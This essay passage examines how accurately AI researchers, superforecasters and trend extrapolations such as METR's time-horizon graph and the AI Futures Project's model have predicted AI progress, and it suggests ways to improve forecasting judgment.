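### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has probably kept the most thorough public record of forecasts of any AI practitioner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Eight years later, he concluded that they had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, even though many readers had considered them very pessimistic.

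Brooks's record is less impressive than it looks, because most of his forecasts give only an earliest date. In mid-2026, he marked six of them correct before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One was that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. That forecast would be just as correct if such a robot arrived in 2080. Anyone who expected slow progress in robotics could have scored well on such questions without knowing when anything would happen.

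Forecasts that something will happen by a given date are a harder test, and Brooks did worse on them. He expected talking assistants with long-term memory to be in use by 2025 and tourist flights to the edge of space to take off more than once a week by 2026. By his own grading, he was too optimistic about both. His most successful forecast was that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the ideas behind it. Large language models fit this very well. Brooks says he had no idea they would be the next big thing and was lucky with the date.

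He also grades his own forecasts, which leaves room for judgment. His category "hemming and hawing" covers technology that appears to have arrived early but, in his view, isn't what companies promised, such as driverless taxis that get help from people in a control room. He doesn't always judge in his own favour. When he checked whether driverless taxis would reach 50 large US cities before 2028, he counted those with remote helpers, which made his forecast easier to refute.

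His forecasts are mostly about machines that have to work in the physical world, and rarely cover software, where AI has advanced fastest since 2018. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so his record is some evidence that experience deploying robots helps in forecasting their deployment. He seems to know where this expertise ends. He nearly included a forecast that Bitcoin would fall to $200, which would have been badly wrong, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency.

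### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade to build AI agents that one could hire like an employee or an intern. Leading practitioners rarely explain where such intuitive estimates come from, but Karpathy did when Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year or fifty. He said he was relying on intuition and on about 15 years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

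Karpathy's 15 years of watching predictions were better than no feedback, and he had learned from his own mistakes as well as other people's. But 15 years contain only one complete ten-year period, and the predictions all concerned the same few events. He had mostly learned that people attempt things too early, so, unsurprisingly, he expected the next attempt to be early too.

In October 2025, Karpathy listed several things that AI agents lacked, including continual learning. Within two months, agents had improved enough to change how he worked. He told a podcast in March 2026 that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to writing 20% in December, and had hardly typed a line since (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder quotes his view that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain the change. Companies had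 used more data and computation, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step, until handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. So Karpathy had correctly identified a weakness but overestimated how much it would hold agents back, at least in programming.

His reversal was smaller than some accounts suggest. In the October interview, he also called the early agents extremely impressive and said he used them every day. His ten-year forecast was about agents that could replace an employee, and nobody can judge it before 2035 unless such agents arrive sooner. Changing his mind about coding agents doesn't mean he has withdrawn that forecast.

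### Forecasts from inside the laboratories

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, argued in an essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that people were treating the current faults of AI as lasting limits. He extended METR's graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete, and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He also expected a model to match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026.

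The first forecast came true. By July 2026, models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Wiblin cautions that the tasks are cleanly specified, that METR's threshold is a 50% success rate, and that a person who already knew the code might need as little as a tenth of the time. A full day of ordinary office work would be a harder test. The second forecast is not due until the end of December, and people will probably disagree about what counts as "many industries".

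It is hard to say how much Schrittwieser's experience contributed. METR's graph was public, so anybody could have extended it. Perhaps his years of training models gave him the confidence to trust it when others didn't. But even people who follow the measure closely have underestimated its growth. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence published a forecast of the same quantity for the end of 2026, and by early March its author considered the forecast clearly too low.

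Laboratory leaders have also erred in the other direction, by predicting progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In July 2026, Wiblin gave Anthropic's own figure as 80%. The milestone was therefore at least ten months late even at Anthropic, and other software companies were presumably further behind. Amodei's forecast still looks much better than a forecast of decades.

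In the same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", defined partly as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It also predicted that, by early 2027, AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. Models had passed roughly that point by mid-2026, so this prediction was slightly too cautious about software, whether or not Anthropic's forecast proves right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026, raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

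### Why famous predictions give no success rate

These cases include forecasts that were too early, too late and about right, but counting them wouldn't show how often researchers are right. Hinton's remark is famous because it was dramatic and failed. If it had come true, it would now seem obvious, and if he had said 40 years, hardly anyone would have repeated it. Suppose researchers made 200 public forecasts and 90% were good. Someone could still write a long article about the 20 bad ones to argue that experts are always wrong, and someone else could use the 180 good ones to argue the opposite. To find a success rate, you would have to collect all of a group's forecasts before knowing how any of them turned out.

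Hinton's case alone is enough to show that great skill with neural networks doesn't guarantee a good forecast about their use, even five or ten years ahead. Schrittwieser's shows that a practitioner can get a date right, but he was looking less than a year ahead and had a graph to follow. No practitioner in these cases used intuition to predict a date correctly many years ahead, unless one counts Brooks's lucky guess about the next big thing.

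### Superforecasters face the same objection

If the sceptic is right, superforecasters' AGI dates deserve no special trust either. Some superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and others by being accurate on a public forecasting site. Most of their questions were about politics and world events, so they got plenty of good feedback on those subjects, but none on forecasts about AI in the 2040s.

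Superforecasters may have learned habits that work on any subject, such as starting from base rates and changing their minds in small steps. But the claim that these habits carry over to AI needs evidence, just as the researchers' claim does. Base rates are harder to find for AI than for elections or wars, because it is unclear what AGI should be compared with. Comparing it to another technology, like electricity, gives a very different answer from comparing it to the arrival of a new intelligent species. Superforecasters also did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have resolved so far, though AI advanced quickly on all of them.

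Some forecasters imagine a scale from geopolitics to chess. Careful generalists can compete with specialists in geopolitics because anyone who follows the news has a passable understanding of it. In chess, general forecasting skill won't help someone find a better move than a grandmaster. AI forecasting lies somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, and its position probably differs from one part of a forecast to another. Explaining why models fail a benchmark is closer to chess, while predicting whether governments will restrict AI is closer to geopolitics. A group could therefore deserve trust on one part but not the other, as with fractionated expertise.

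A small pilot study that METR published with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 supports this. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would see as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computation used with improvements in methods, so a new model that uses twice the computation and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

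The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank mostly because the superforecasters raised their estimates. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about whether AI would become that capable than about what would follow if it did. People can therefore settle part of the disagreement before 2029 by watching whether AI succeeds at month-long projects.

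The experts' near-identical answers are odd, though. If progress could triple only after AI had mastered such projects, their medians would imply about a 98% chance (0.20 / 0.205) that it would triple once AI had mastered them. The superforecasters' medians would imply about 44% (0.08 / 0.18). Medians from different questions don't have to be consistent in this way, and with eight people one changed answer can move them, so the 98% is probably an accident. The experts also weren't typical machine learning researchers. METR also accepted people with experience of forecasting AI, and only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research.

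The two groups were much further apart on what faster progress would do to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the upheaval. Experience with training runs might help researchers judge whether a speed-up means AGI, but it is little help in predicting how fast power stations can be built.

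## Trend extrapolation compared with researchers' judgment

Extrapolating from past trends is an alternative to relying on researchers' intuition about AI. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend. Psychologists have reported similar results since the 1950s, though mostly for predictions about patients rather than technology.

### Why simple rules often beat experts

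In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, and still did better in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein cite a 2000 review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

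The cues in these studies were mostly weak. Statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, and a formula gives each cue the same weight every time. A person who sees the same case twice often gives two different answers. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgments it was based on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency.

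Suppose a formula's scores correlate with the outcomes at 0.4. An expert uses the same weights, but mood and tiredness add random noise with the same variance as the scores. The expert's correlation falls to 0.4 / √2, about 0.28.

Kahneman and Klein think formulas also beat human judgment when outcomes are so predictable that people err only when their attention lapses. Forecasting a model's loss from a scaling law is close to that case. Forecasting AGI is much closer to the cases with weak cues, but that doesn't mean a formula for it exists. The formulas in the 136 studies predicted outcomes for many separate people, whereas AI has only one history.

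### Extending METR's line by a year

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting shows METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work on its own.

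Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report from November, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon t months later will be:

H(t) = 27 × 2^(t/d) hours

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours grows to 27 × 2^3.33, or about 272 hours, after a year. The table also includes a slower rate (METR's original estimate for 2019 to early 2025) and a slightly faster one.

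| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours |
| 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,743 hours |
| 3 months | 432 hours | 6,912 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours, so the forecasts for one year ahead range from about two weeks to two and a half months of work. The forecasts for two years ahead range from under two months to almost three and a half years.

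### How earlier projections turned out

In March 2025 METR estimated that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. It estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Over the next 20 months, doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to about 6 hours. Doubling every four months, the apparent rate since 2024, would have brought it to just under 27 hours, almost exactly what METR found. The match is partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the slower rate was off by a factor of more than four.

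The faster, four-month line also predicted progress better than one informed argument for a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August. One reason was that companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while the four-month line would have given about two hours.

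Expert panellists made the opposite mistake in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, their median forecast for the end of the year was an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours. That matches a seven-month doubling time, whereas a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. A new model almost reached 3.4 hours within weeks, so the experts would probably have done better by extending the recent trend.

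In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made another projection, which can't yet be checked against its end date. It extended the four-month doubling trend to a horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2027. From 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours by about September 2027.

### Five requirements for a rule

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for relying on a rule: confidence in the list of variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the rule obsolete.

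METR needs at least a week or two to test each model, but anyone can then extend the trend line for free.

The choice of variables is less reliable, because the trend line uses only one, the date. Models improve because companies add computation and data and find better methods, and the date can stand in for these causes only while they continue at their usual pace.

The outcome can be measured, but not very precisely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. At the current rate of doubling, an error of that size moves a forecast date by only about four months.

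Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Developers may also distort the measure by training models on tasks like those in its benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the benchmark had few tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, and that METR's published sources describe what those tasks involve.

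Fithian's data cover 26 AI models, but these are not independent cases, because the later models build on the earlier ones. A formula that is wrong about one patient may be right about the next hundred, but if AI progress slows, every forecast that extends the trend will be wrong at once.

### Conditions that change

The requirement that conditions stay the same is the hardest to meet. METR's seven-month doubling time was already out of date when it was published. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, mainly on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have accelerated as much.

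The pace could now change in either direction. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Its argument was that companies had been raising the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once the share is large. Experience with training runs might provide this kind of insight. But tenfold a year is the same as doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not shown up by METR's November report, though it could still come in 2027.

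Progress could instead speed up further as AI does more of the research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace, and that a shortage of computation hasn't prevented this. He thinks this refutes the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that computation could still limit progress later.

The trend line can't show how long the trend will last. METR fits an exponential curve because it matches past data much better than a straight line. But an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, looks just like an exponential in its early part. METR notes that when fitting an S-shaped curve to such data, tiny differences can greatly change the level at which it flattens. Extending the exponential by a year is a reasonable bet, since the doubling time has clearly changed only once since 2019, but extending it by ten years assumes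 that AI progress will be more stable than it has ever been.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, and continuing the trend from there would give a score of 188 a year later. The score would be 184 at a rate of 10 points a year and 202 at 28 points a year.

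The faster rate is plausible. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, which is more than four months of progress at the old rate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic also appears on the index.

Nobody knows what a model that scores 188 will be able to do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

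### What a benchmark says about real work

The same problem affects time horizons. METR's tasks are cleanly specified, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

METR's November report included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff were unimpressed by the new evaluations models designed for them. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on the coding and optimization tasks, and they were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

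*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend lines with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation from the Epoch index gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam divides this by 133 to match OpenAI's real work and by 177 to match Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare the companies' own models with the best available. Naam's like-for-like ratios are 33 and 41.

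The 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons may matter less for forecasts than its size suggests. If both horizons grew at the same rate, real-work horizons would stay five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend lines predicted. If that continues, the delay will lengthen. Four months of data from one company can't show whether the delay is constant or growing. Researchers who use these models every day have relevant experience, but their estimates of how much AI helps them have been unreliable.

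### The AI Futures Project's model

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, combine trends with explicit estimates of what the trends leave out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of one part of their method, for predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. An Automated Coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

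The key quantity is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings and therefore about 21 months. The table shows how this time changes if one estimate changes.

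| Estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | November 2027 |

In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. He thinks the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this won't distort the doubling time unless the bias is growing. Their answers implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he chose five months, partly because two researchers he respects felt that growth was slower.

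Extrapolating a trend with a formula still relies on intuition, because forecasters use it to choose the inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. In August, the three forecasters used the same forecasting model but gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

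Automating research also requires research taste, since an AI that writes perfect code may still run the wrong experiments. The AI Futures model compares AI's taste with that of human researchers. If AI now matches the median researcher, the best researchers are three standard deviations better, and AI gains two standard deviations a year, it would catch up with the best in 18 months. If it starts one standard deviation below the median, it would take 24 months. Somebody has to estimate both AI's current taste and how fast it improves, and TasteVal, the most direct test so far, covers only experiments that can be scored quickly.

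In November, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in research taste and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. They also reran the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is how they interpreted METR's estimate for Anthropic. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the typical one, AI had matched the median researcher's taste by September 2026.

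That February date deserves less trust than the calculation behind it might suggest. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. An outcome the model considered so unlikely probably means that something in the model is wrong, and the simulations that match the outcome share the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues agree that the model failed, and they looked for the cause without reaching a firm conclusion. The estimate of 1.7 is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

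### How researchers could improve their judgment

Nanda advises researchers to write down what they expect from each experiment. They could also record the fitted curve's prediction, where one exists. After a few dozen runs, they would know whether their adjustments to the curve made it more or less accurate. The best evidence for keeping such records is that meteorologists are well calibrated, but meteorologists also have good cues and computer models. This practice should improve researchers' judgment about training runs, but it might not improve their forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

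Scoring forecasts every year is closer to the long-range task. After grading AI 2027's forecasts for 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at the slower pace they had measured, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Steinhardt and Todd made better forecasts after checking their old ones. But these are a few motivated people who chose to publish their scores, and regular scoring did not prevent the AI Futures model's large miss in November.

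Klein's premortem can be used without knowing any outcomes. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down why, and they take turns reading out a reason, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because organisations tend to suppress doubts once they commit to a plan. They cite a 1989 study of "prospective hindsight", which found that people think of more criticisms when told an outcome is certain. More criticisms need not mean more accurate probabilities, so the support for using a premortem on forecasts is weak.

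The exercise takes a few minutes, though, and suits trend lines well if forecasters imagine results both below and above their forecast. A team that expects a 272-hour horizon in November 2027 could first imagine that the result was 60 hours and list possible reasons, such as reinforcement learning no longer producing gains or a war cutting off the supply of chips. Then it could do the same for 2,000 hours. Someone who can easily explain both results should probably give a wider range.
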